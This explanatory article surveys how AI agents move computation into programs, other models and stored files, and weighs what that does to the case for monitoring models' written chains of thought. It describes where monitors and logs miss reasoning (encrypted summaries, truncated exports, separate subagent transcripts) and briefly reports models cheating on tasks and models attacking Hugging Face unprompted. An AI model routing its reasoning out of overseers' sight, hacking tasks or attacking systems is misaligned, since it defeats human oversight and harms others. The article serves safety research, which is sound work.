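# Offloading agent computation to code, tools and external memory

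## Why might capable models have to think in readable text?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, receives the result, and continues. Agents can offload a good deal of their work, which means having a program, another model or a data store handle what the model would otherwise work through in its own written reasoning. Offloading bears on a well-known argument in AI safety. AI companies use automated monitors to read their models' written reasoning for signs of harmful or unauthorized plans. Part of the case for relying on these monitors is that a model has nowhere else to do its long reasoning, but an agent with a computer can do some of it there.

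### Forward passes, chains of thought and serial work

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce each token, it runs its network once over all the text so far, which is called a forward pass. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which turn the text into lists of numbers and pass them through a stack of layers. Designers fix the number of layers, commonly several dozen, before training, and in the standard design a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. The network then outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next forward pass.

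A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. At first people simply asked models to write one. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones, mostly by rewarding correct final answers and leaving the reasoning ungraded. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, government and academia, describes this lack of grading as a safety opportunity. Training pushes a model's final answers to look harmless but puts much less of that pressure on the chain of thought, which may therefore reveal things the answers would not, such as an intention to misbehave.

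The argument also needs a distinction between work that splits up and work that doesn't. To add a thousand numbers, five hundred helpers can each add one pair, half as many can add the results in pairs, and after ten rounds the total is there. Now take the number 2, square it, keep the remainder on division by 997, square that, and go on: 4, 16, 256, 731. Every step needs the remainder from the step before, so a second helper working on the same sequence would just stand and wait. That is serial computation. (For a small prime like 997 there are mathematical shortcuts. For suitably chosen large numbers nobody knows a way to reach the thousandth remainder much faster than by taking the thousand steps.)

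Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe the same contrast in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple operations wired together. If every operation has its own processor, the running time depends only on the circuit's depth, meaning the longest path from an input to an output. A forward pass is very wide but not very deep, so it can do a huge number of operations at once but only a limited number in sequence. Planning seems poorly suited to a forward pass because, under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve the general problem of planning a sequence of actions under uncertainty.

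### The readable-thinking argument

Korbak and colleagues give the argument in prose. Laid out as premises, it runs:

1. The most severe harms that a model could cause require long reasoning.
2. A forward pass allows only a limited amount of serial computation.
3. Longer reasoning must therefore pass through tokens that the model writes.
4. People can read those tokens.

If all four hold, a model that tries to do something terrible has to do at least some of the work where an overseer can see it.

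A transformer needs written tokens for long chains of reasoning because information cannot move back down through its layers during a forward pass. It moves up the layers, and attention carries it from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A result computed in layer 40 is available to layer 41, at that position and all later ones, but never to layer 3. The number of layers therefore limits a chain of internal steps, however long the text is. The only way past this limit is to output a token, which joins the text and enters the bottom layer on the next pass. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues call the chain of thought "the only way that information can flow down from later to earlier layers".

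Reasoning written out as text has been compared to working memory, meaning a store of intermediate results that later reasoning can pick up and manipulate. People who multiply two four-digit numbers usually need paper for the partial products, and a transformer uses its own output in the same way.

From this they derive what they call the externalized reasoning property. When a task is hard enough, a transformer "must" keep its intermediate results in the chain of thought, and people can "by default" understand what it writes there. The "must" follows from the transformer's architecture, but the architecture doesn't stop a model from giving its tokens private meanings. People can understand the text by default because models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and to do that well they have to use words roughly as people use them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the result a natural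 language prior, and they expect it to weaken as training adds other incentives, such as the reward for getting hard problems right.

### What the mathematics supports

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already proved a version of the claim that writing things down adds serial power, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They fix the number of layers and the precision of the arithmetic, and let the input grow longer. A transformer that answers directly can then compute only what circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute when their depth doesn't grow with the input. Such circuits cannot even tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones.

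If the same transformer first writes T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, whatever the circuit's depth. The gates are numbered so that each one comes after the gates that feed it, and the transformer writes one token per gate. At each step, it looks up which gate is next, uses attention to fetch that gate's two inputs from the text, computes the gate's value, and writes the value as the next token. Once written, a value that took a long sequence of operations to reach becomes an ordinary input. Li and colleagues say that writing the value "resets" its depth to zero.

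This also explains an earlier finding that models which print a row of dots before answering do no better than models which answer at once. The dots take up as many forward passes as real reasoning would, but they carry no intermediate results back to the model's first layer. Very short chains of thought don't help either, at least in the limit the theorem describes. If the number of written tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input length, a shallow circuit of manageable size can try every possible chain in parallel.

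Li and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on four problems. One, addition with remainders, splits easily into parts that can be computed in parallel. Researchers believe the other three are serial: composing long sequences of permutations of five objects, repeated squaring like the example above, and evaluating logic circuits. Some networks learned only the final answers, others learned to write out hand-designed intermediate steps, and a third group received those steps as extra training targets but could not feed them back in as input. The third group controlled for the possibility that a chain of thought helps only because it contains more training material. On the three serial problems, the networks that wrote out the steps did far better than both other groups, especially when they had few layers. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on the permutation problem was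 mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five numbers.

The theorem supports only limited conclusions. It shows that suitable network weights exist, but training may or may not find them. It also allows a different network for every input length. For transformers with somewhat more precise arithmetic, the gap between models that write out intermediate steps and models that don't rests on a standard but unproved conjecture. Because the theorem concerns ever longer inputs at a fixed depth, we can't use it to work out how demanding a task a particular model could complete without writing anything down. It also has no bearing on whether people can read the tokens. The "chain of thought" in the construction is a long sequence of true and false values, and an overseer could see all of them without knowing what the circuit was for.

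### Having to think aloud, and tending to

Models often write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the *necessity* to think out loud, where the model cannot do the task otherwise, from the *propensity* to do so, where it could work silently but usually doesn't. Both are useful to a monitor. Models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026, and a policy researcher told Fortune that reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent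 depth"?*).

It is unclear how much of this success comes from models needing to reason in text rather than doing so out of habit. The difference matters because a habit could disappear if developers penalized long reasoning to save money, or if a model learned that someone was reading. Necessity is more durable, since a model that cannot do a task without written reasoning has to keep writing it, although it might still learn to disguise it. An innocent-looking chain of thought is also weak evidence of innocence if the model could have planned the misdeed without writing it down.

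The argument does not require that a chain of thought be a complete or accurate record. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes what a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would need from the chain of thought. It allows for text that plays no part in the real reasoning, and for silent reasoning on harmless tasks. The safety case would fail if the model could do dangerous tasks without readable reasoning, either by writing no reasoning or by encoding it.

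Two of the premises look weaker than the rest. One is that the worst harms need difficult reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues leave open. They think a model would probably need it to commit sabotage or to copy itself out of its developer's control, since both take planning and evasion. But an agent that already has authority over a payment system or a power plant may need little thought to do damage, and organizations keep giving agents more of that authority.

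Developers can also change the limit on how much serial computation a model does in a forward pass. Kahn reports that OpenAI built part of its Astra model with "recurrent depth", which sends information through the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current models remains "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote his reply alongside the observation that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. They think greater depth may be part of the cause but do not claim to know. Several of the critics Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies could copy the technique and take it much further.

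A model's ability to reason without a chain of thought depends on more than its depth. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without a chain of thought, and they expect monitoring to get harder as models grow more intelligent. The safety argument can still hold despite some improvement in this ability, as long as dangerous tasks stay well beyond what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. To track the effect of architecture, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a readable intermediate step.

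### Where agents come in

When a model works alone with its own text, as assumed above, written reasoning is the only route from its late layers back to its early ones, but an agent has other routes as well.

If the squaring example is extended to a thousand steps, a model working alone has to write out each remainder in turn (or find a shortcut), and a reader can check each one. A model with a programming tool can instead write a three-line loop. Other software runs the loop and returns a single number, which enters the model's input at the bottom layer just as a written token would. The model gets the result of a thousand serial steps without needing deeper forward passes, and the other 999 remainders don't appear in its chain of thought.

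An agent can also save a note to a file in one session and load it in another, days later, when the reasoning that led to the note is no longer in the model's context. Such a file fits Korbak and colleagues' description of working memory, since it holds intermediate results for further reasoning to use, but it isn't part of the chain of thought.

Part of the argument still holds. The model had to write the program to start the loop, and it had to write the note before it could use it later, so as long as tools take in and return text, whatever leaves the network leaves as tokens. But people usually take the premise to make the stronger claim that the reasoning itself is in those tokens, in the kind of prose that models learned from human writers. A request to run some code may contain very little reasoning. If an agent can send its long computations through programs, other models and stored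 files, it is unclear whether the thinking behind a dangerous plan still has to appear anywhere a person could read it.

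## How does an agent compute outside its reasoning text?

A language model only produces text. When an agent runs a program, the model writes a request, called a tool call, in an agreed format, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. Engineers often call this software the harness.

Today's agents alternate between reasoning and acting, and many of their actions consist of running code they have just written. This combines two ideas from 2022. *ReAct* (2022) alternated reasoning text with actions, such as looking something up through Wikipedia's programming interface, so that the model could use each result in its next piece of reasoning. *PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language models, had the model write its reasoning steps as a program and left the solving to a Python interpreter. Models of the time often split a problem into the right steps but made mistakes in carrying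 them out, which an interpreter avoids. An interpreter doesn't correct a badly posed problem, though, because it runs a wrong program as reliably as a right one, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

### Once around the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the records that OpenAI's coding agent Codex produces as it works. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README.

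1. The harness, which runs on the user's computer, sends OpenAI's server a list of items: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message.
2. The model replies with two new items. One holds its reasoning, and the other is a tool call that names the shell tool and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.
3. The harness runs the command and adds a third item containing the output, with an ID that ties it to the call.
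4. The harness sends the whole list back, with the new items at the end. The contents of the file are now part of the model's input, and the model decides what to do next.

The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

The list contains the command and its output as plain text. For the reasoning, the harness receives only a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The user's record of the session therefore covers the agent's actions more completely than its reasoning. When the list grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that includes another encrypted item, which Bolin says "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the conversation so far.

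Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on much the same cycle. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how it handles a request to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude first runs the test suite and finds three failures. It then reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the suite again, and all three tests pass. Finally, it tells the user that the bug is fixed. The harness emits a message containing any text and tool calls after each model response, and another containing the result after each tool runs. Developers can also add their own checks, which Anthropic calls hooks, to inspect a tool call before it runs and block it if needed.

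A program's intermediate steps don't appear in these messages unless the program prints them. The record of the first test run contains a command and a report of three failures, but not the values the tests computed or the order in which the code's functions called one another. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the documentation for a service that runs Claude's code on Anthropic's machines, lists everything a command returns: the printed output, any error messages, a number indicating success or failure, and any files the command put in one designated folder. Files saved anywhere else stay in the container, the sealed-off environment where the code runs. A program's variables normally disappear when it ends, but newer versions of the service can keep the Python interpreter running between requests. The variables then remain in the container but still don't appear in the conversation.

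A company that uses agents may see even less, because it often watches them through exported logs instead of full transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, this export is off by default. When turned on, it records model and tool names, the duration of each step and usually token counts. Recording prompts, commands and outputs requires separate settings. The fullest of these exports entire requests and responses but removes the model's extended thinking. Another log format that Anthropic documents truncates any piece of text over 512 characters in a tool's input, so the log might keep only the opening lines of a long program. These limits apply only to what customers export; the conversation itself still passes through Anthropic's servers.

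### Three places to send the work

An agent can send work to a program, to another model, or to a store such as a file or database. The harness records all three the same way, as a tool call followed by a result, but the work in each happens in a different place.

| Route | What goes out | What comes back | Where the serial steps take place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program | Code or a command | Printed output, errors, selected files | On an ordinary processor |
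| Querying another model | Instructions, usually in prose | The other model's final answer | In the other model's forward passes and chain of thought |
| Writing to a store | Notes or data | A confirmation, and later the contents | In the agent's own model, before it writes and after it reads |

Besides doing arithmetic, a program can call the agent's other tools. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether twenty employees have kept to their budgets. If Claude makes each lookup directly, it goes through the loop twenty times and takes in thousands of expense items. It can instead write one script that makes all twenty lookups, compares the totals with the limits and prints only the names of those who overspent. The expense items then never enter the model's context. The developer's software answers each of the script's lookups, so here the developer can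 see intermediate results that the model cannot.

When an agent delegates work to another model, that model may still write out a chain of thought, but in a different transcript. Claude Code can start subagents, which are further copies of the loop with their own conversations. According to Anthropic, a subagent doesn't see the main agent's earlier messages, and only its final response returns to the main agent. A subagent might read fifty files and consider several explanations of a bug, but add only a paragraph to the main transcript. If the customer has turned on tracing, the exported log nests the subagent's calls under the call that started it, so an overseer can at least tell that the other transcript exists.

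Saving a file helps an agent compute when something later reads the file back. The write itself computes nothing, and when Claude creates a file through the code execution service, the reply contains little more than whether the file already existed. Anthropic gives an example in which two separate requests share a container. The first asks Claude to save a random number in a file, and the second asks it to read the number and square it. The second request includes none of the first conversation, so the number passes between them only through the file. A long calculation can continue in the same way, with each stretch of serial work starting from a saved result.

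### A million squarings

The repeated-squaring sequence from the previous section comes from cryptography. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposes a way to encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until a chosen amount of time has passed. The key is hidden behind a calculation with a known number of steps, which must be done one after another and so can't be divided among several computers to finish sooner. At each step, the solver squares the previous result and takes the remainder on division by a number N. The puzzle's maker sets the number of steps.

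If we start with 2 and repeatedly square the number, keeping the remainder after dividing by N = 187, the first five values are 4, 16, 69, 86 and 103. The third is 69 because 16 squared is 256, and 256 minus 187 is 69. Suppose an agent needs the value after a million squarings.

A model that works only in text could write out the million remainders, one per line. If each number and each line break takes one token, the list is two million tokens long. The model could also make a mistake on any line. Even if it got only one squaring in 100,000 wrong, it would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing without an error. The advantage of writing out the list is that a reader could check any line.

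With a programming tool, the model can write this instead:

```python
x = 2
for _ in range(1_000_000): x = x * x % 187
print(x)
```

An ordinary computer runs the program in a fraction of a second and prints 86. This adds a few dozen tokens of code and one two-digit number to the transcript. Because the program uses no outside data, an overseer who wanted the other remainders could add a print statement and run it again. That wouldn't work if the program had read a web page that has since changed.

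The tool isn't really necessary for an N this small, because a model could work out the millionth value in a few lines. The value after 103 is 137 and the next is 69 again, so from the third value on the sequence cycles through 69, 86, 103 and 137. The fourth value is 86, and so is every fourth value after it, including the millionth.

Another shortcut doesn't depend on spotting a cycle. After t squarings, the start value 2 has been raised to the power 2ᵗ. Since 187 is 11 × 17, number theory lets us replace that exponent with its remainder on division by (11 − 1) × (17 − 1) = 160. For a million squarings the remainder is 96, and 2⁹⁶ leaves 86 on division by 187. This takes a handful of multiplications instead of a million. A puzzle's maker uses the same trick to prepare the answer quickly.

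The trick requires the prime factors of N. Anyone can use it when the modulus is a prime, such as 997 in the previous section. Rivest and colleagues therefore multiply two large secret primes to get N, then discard the primes. Finding the number that corresponds to 160 is then as hard as factoring N, and they know of no faster method than doing the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that there isn't one. Still, LCS35, a public puzzle of this kind from the 1990s, went unsolved for about two decades. Rivest congratulated its first solvers, who had only just finished, in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*.

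With an N of 2,048 bits, a common size in cryptography, each remainder has up to 617 digits. Writing out a million of them would take more than 600 million digits. The program is still three lines, apart from the longer N, and prints one number. This is the case that matters for the readable-thinking argument, because a model with neither the factors of N nor a tool has no known way to avoid writing out the steps.

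### A machine built from prompts and a memory

In the squaring example, a separate processor does the serial work. Schuurmans (2023) asked in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* how much a model could compute if the outside software did little more than store and fetch text.

On its own, a model with a limited context that always picks the likeliest next token is a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible states and no other memory. Only finitely many texts fit in its context, and each one determines what the model writes next. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, combines a finite-state machine with a tape of unlimited length. At each step it reads the symbol at its current position on the tape, and a fixed table of rules determines which symbol it writes there, which direction it moves one place, and which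 state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, and so carry out any algorithm, if its tape starts with the right description on it.

Schuurmans used a very small universal machine with fifteen states and two symbols, 0 and 1. The tape is a dictionary in ordinary software, which stores a value under each position number. The dictionary also contains the current position and fifteen prompts, one for each state of the machine. One step works as follows:

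1. The software fetches the current prompt from an entry called `op`.
2. It fills in the blanks in the prompt with values from the dictionary, including the symbol at the current position.
3. The language model reads the prompt and writes a short line of assignments, which give the symbol to store, whether to add or subtract one from the position, and which prompt to put in `op`.
4. The software finds these assignments by simple pattern matching, updates the dictionary and starts again, unless the new entry in `op` is "halt".

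Suppose the machine is in state A at position 42 and reads a 0 there. The rule for this case is to write 0, move right and enter state B. The model outputs a line that makes the software store 0 at position 42, change the position to 43 and put the prompt for state B in `op`. The next step starts from these stored values, so the model doesn't need to remember the previous step.

The machine has fifteen states and two symbols, which make thirty combinations. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 distinct cases. Schuurmans tested each one on Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, with no further training and always choosing the most likely next token. The model answered all 29 correctly. That is enough for a proof, because every step of every computation on this machine is one of those cases. If the dictionary matches the tape before a step, it also matches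 after the step, and this holds for as long as the computation runs.

The pattern matching had to be simple, or a critic could have said that the software was doing the computing. Even so, a follow-up paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), treats the need for any outside parser as a weakness of the result.

The proof matters less in practice than the paper's title might suggest. It assumes unlimited memory. The prompts were also fragile. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed the test, and that instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else" never worked reliably. Most importantly, the model only stands in for a table with 29 entries, and each step of a primitive machine requires a full model call. The proof doesn't show whether the model could think of a useful algorithm.

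Later work suggests that universality is even easier to achieve. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) got a version of Meta's openly available Llama 4 to follow all 1,857 rules of another universal system, with the growing text as its only memory. They did the same with networks whose weights were still random, after training a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols. These networks had not been trained, so universality in this sense cannot be a sign of skill.

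A system's computing power seems to depend more on its memory and how it reads that memory than on the model. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) concludes that a tool's memory and interface determine whether it adds computing power to a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) compares agents with a limited context and finds that ReAct, modelled as an agent that works through nested subtasks and returns from each in turn, is less powerful than a Turing machine. In this framework, agents become as powerful as a Turing machine if they can look up any of their earlier results under an unlimited supply of labels, roughly as they could with a folder of named files.

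The theorem of Li and colleagues in the previous section allowed a different network for each input length. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that one fixed transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. Rounding eventually makes the signals that mark each token's position repeat, and some attention weights shrink to zero. The same kind of network can imitate any Turing machine if it runs in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools. This is consistent with the Llama result, because the software there slid a window along the text and showed the model only two symbols at a time, which already amounts to managing a memory for the model.

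Qiao and colleagues also tried a loop of this kind with real models on arithmetic. It did much better than a single response on long expressions but sometimes worse on short ones, since one bad call makes the answer wrong. An agent with a Python interpreter can avoid most of those calls, because the interpreter is a general-purpose computer limited only by time and memory, and the model only has to write a correct program once.

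## How much do tools add, and where does the gain come from?

An interpreter could help a model in two ways. Writing a program might make the model reason more clearly, since code has to spell out every step, or running the program might help, because an interpreter doesn't make slips. This matters for the readable-thinking argument because the useful reasoning is still in the model's text if writing helps, but if running helps, the useful steps happen on a processor and the transcript contains only the instructions for them.

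### Writing a program and running it

Earlier studies usually compared prose reasoning with executed code, which changes both things at once. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, added a condition in between. They gave six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding the shortest route through a network. Every problem had one correct answer that software could check. The models tried each problem in three ways:

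| Condition | What carries out the steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in prose, with code forbidden | The model | 17.2% |
| Write a Python program and work out its result in text | The model | 17.4% |
| Write a Python program and run it | Python | 48.8% |

Writing a program without running it added 0.15 percentage points to the prose score, too little to distinguish from chance. Running the program added 31.6 points. The programs were the same in both conditions, so the difference between them must come from execution.

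Running the program helped in 33.1% of cases, where the program was right but the model made a mistake when simulating it, and hurt in 1.6%, where the program was wrong but the model still reached the right answer. The difference is the 31.5 points that execution gained over simulation. The 1.6% may overstate how often models correct for flaws in their own code, because a model can ignore its program and answer the question directly.

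Prose might still contain some insight that code leaves out. To test this, Tong and colleagues had models translate programs back into prose, then supplied the translation along with the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 39% of questions correctly with no reasoning supplied, 52% with the translated programs and 56.5% with its own original prose. The programs seem to contain most of what the prose did, though perhaps not all.

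The gain depends heavily on the task. On hard optimization problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, accuracy rose from 17% to 70%. On ten of the 40 tasks, accuracy was zero in all three conditions. Some of those tasks involved sorting, which Python does with a single command, so a problem with the answer format or the grading seems more likely than a real inability to do them.

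Stronger models may also gain less. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 43% in prose, 41% when simulating its code and about 54% when Python ran it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53%, 73% and 78% in the same three conditions, but its two code scores cover only 158 and 138 of the 350 problems, so they can't be compared fairly with its prose score to judge whether writing code helps a strong model.

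### Why long chains go wrong

A model that follows a procedure in text can make an error at any step, and on many tasks a single error makes the answer wrong. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how quickly accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. In their main puzzle, the model must give a series of swaps between neighbours that puts a row of 8, 12 or 16 items in a given order. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

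Guo and colleagues call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon. For the twelve models they tested, it lay between 19 and 31 steps. They model the chance of an error at step *d* as

ε(*d*) = ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*,

where ε₀ is a basic error rate and the second term makes errors more likely as the chain grows. For GPT-4o, the fitted values give 2% plus another tenth of a percentage point per step, so the error rate is 4% by step 20. The chance of getting through *d* steps without an error is then at most about exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²), which falls to one half at 22 steps. If the rate stayed at 2%, that would take about 35 steps.

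Accuracy declines steadily both before and after the horizon, and the 50% standard is arbitrary. By the same formula, a user who wanted 95% reliability would have to stop after two or three steps. Guo and colleagues attribute the rising error rate to attention, which they think spreads more thinly as the text gets longer. The evidence for this is weak, since by their own estimate the spread they measured accounts for only about a tenth of the increase.

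The researchers also gave the models an exact solver for the puzzle. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, accuracy was 76–94% with the solver and 17–42% without it. Other kinds of help raised accuracy much less. Telling a model how many swaps it needed added 4 to 7 percentage points. Encouraging it to reason for longer added about one, as did training a small model on 5,000 ideal solutions. Because the solver came ready-made, the gap is an upper limit on what a model could gain by writing its own.

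The figure of 19 to 31 steps does not necessarily apply to other tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in a single response, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Each step meant looking up a value and combining it with a running result. The number of steps a model can complete in text evidently depends on how hard each step is, as well as on the model. Models that didn't write out their reasoning struggled to get past a few steps even on this simpler task, as expected from the readable-thinking argument.

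Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested newer models on a task of adjustable length. Each problem has a hidden formula made of many small logical terms. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 examples of the formula's inputs and outputs, and has to identify the next term from 220 possibilities. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each of the 32 outputs, cancel that contribution, and find the term that explains what is left. All the necessary information is in the prompt, but the calculation gets longer as *g* grows.

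| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Another four requests to Sol failed because the server was overloaded.) The accuracy of two models much stronger than GPT-4o also fell almost to the level of guessing when the calculation was long enough, and running code prevented this drop.

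These scores measure single steps. The researchers supplied all the earlier terms correctly, so a model never had to find 127 terms in a row. The calculation also isn't strictly serial, because a solver can evaluate the known terms in any order. So the experiment is better evidence about long, exact work in general than about serial computation.

A follow-up experiment supports Tong and colleagues' explanation. Two smaller Qwen models first solved a problem with 31 known terms by running code. The researchers then turned execution off and set the next problem, leaving the working program and its output in the conversation. The models had one attempt and three revisions, but could not carry out the program themselves. Neither got more than 0.4% right, about what guessing would achieve.

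### Tasks that don't look like calculation

The experiments so far used problems that a programmer would naturally solve with code. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of problems in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*. They let four "instruct" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to write long chains of thought, alternate between prose and Python for up to ten turns. They compared each with a related reasoning model, such as DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1.

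The instruct models also got two worked examples to help them learn to use the tool. For each task, a model attempted five practice problems, and the researchers picked as examples the two solutions that best helped it solve the other practice problems. The scores below are averages over the four pairs. They are percentages correct, except for the creativity task, where the score measures how much the words in a list differ in meaning.

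| Task | Instruct, prose | Instruct, code | Instruct, code and examples | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Writing under constraints (Collie) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| Reading comprehension (MuSR) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Choosing unrelated words (Creativity) | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
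| Reaching a target number (Countdown) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Logic puzzles (Zebra) | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

With code and examples, three of the four instruct models beat their reasoning counterparts on average while writing less text. The reasoning models stayed far ahead on one task, competition mathematics.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the reasoning models had neither the interpreter nor the examples. Access to Python alone raised the instruct models' average only from 46.6 to 48.3, and it lowered their scores on four tasks. Code made a large difference once a model had seen how to use it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by also giving two models the examples without code. DeepSeek V3's average rose from 44.7 to 50.1 with examples alone, and to 70.1 with examples and code. Gemini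 2.0 Flash's rose from 47.6 to 53.5 and then to 68.0.

Some of the improvements did not come from running code. In a sample of transcripts, Gemini did about 80% of its reasoning in code on logic puzzles, 20% on competition mathematics and 10% on the creativity task. It rarely used code on reading comprehension, so its better score there probably owes more to the examples. On typos, it scored 82.2 with examples alone and 72.4 with both examples and code.

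One problem in the constrained writing task asks for a four-sentence paragraph in which each sentence ends with a specified word. The model drafts the paragraph, writes a short program to check the last words, and rewrites the one sentence that fails. The program only checks the rule, but it does so exactly, which the model often fails to do by itself. This is good evidence that code helps beyond arithmetic, at least where part of a task is a rule that a program can check.

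### What has been proved

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove two theorems about how tools extend what a model can do. The first concerns a model's *empirical support*, the set of responses it produces with probability at least ε, where ε is a small threshold. It states that, for some ε and some family of problems, a model's empirical support with a tool strictly contains its empirical support without one.

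The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that assigns a random string of *m* bits to every input and always gives the same string for the same input. Suppose that a correct solution has to include the oracle's output. A model with access to the oracle looks the string up. A model without access has to guess it, so

probability without the tool = probability with the tool × 2⁻ᵐ.

When *m* is large enough, the first probability falls below ε while the second stays above it.

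The proof also requires that the model with the tool can still produce every response the text-only model could. Lin and Xu argue that it can, because it can ignore the tool. This argument works if every response with nonzero probability counts. If a response must have probability of at least ε to count, the proof also requires that adding the tool doesn't make text-only responses less likely, since some could then drop below ε.

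A bigger limitation is that the theorem gives one model a source of information that the other lacks. Python has no random oracle, and it computes real hash functions, such as SHA-256, by a published procedure that a text-only model could in principle carry out step by step. The second theorem is therefore more relevant to ordinary code execution.

Lin and Xu consider a limit on tokens, which covers the prompt, the model's own writing and everything passed to and from the tool. For any such limit, beyond some problem size, a text-only model can no longer carry out a given algorithm but a model with an interpreter can. They assume that a written simulation gets longer as the problem grows, while the program stays about the same length, as with the million squarings in the previous section.

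The theorem is about algorithms, so it doesn't rule out solving the same problem in text by a different method. The squaring sequence had a shortcut when its modulus was 187, because the values soon repeated. Lin and Xu's framework treats spotting the cycle as a separate strategy. A limit on the algorithm is in practice a limit on the problem only when nobody knows a shortcut, as with a very large modulus whose factors are secret.

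*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* proves that tools with a fixed number of internal states add almost no expressive power to recurrent networks with limited precision. With an external tape, however, one fixed controller can solve a certain problem at every size *n*, whereas a controller without tools needs at least 2ⁿ states at size *n*.

Lin and Xu also compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one trained to use Python and the other text-only. They gave each version 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard competition problems. The Python version solved problems that the text-only version never did, amounting to 15.4% of the set, and failed on another 1.8% that the text-only version solved. It stayed about 9 points ahead even on problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as depending mostly on mathematical insight. The text-only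 version may not have had comparable training, so some of the gain might come from training rather than from the tool.

### What stays with the model

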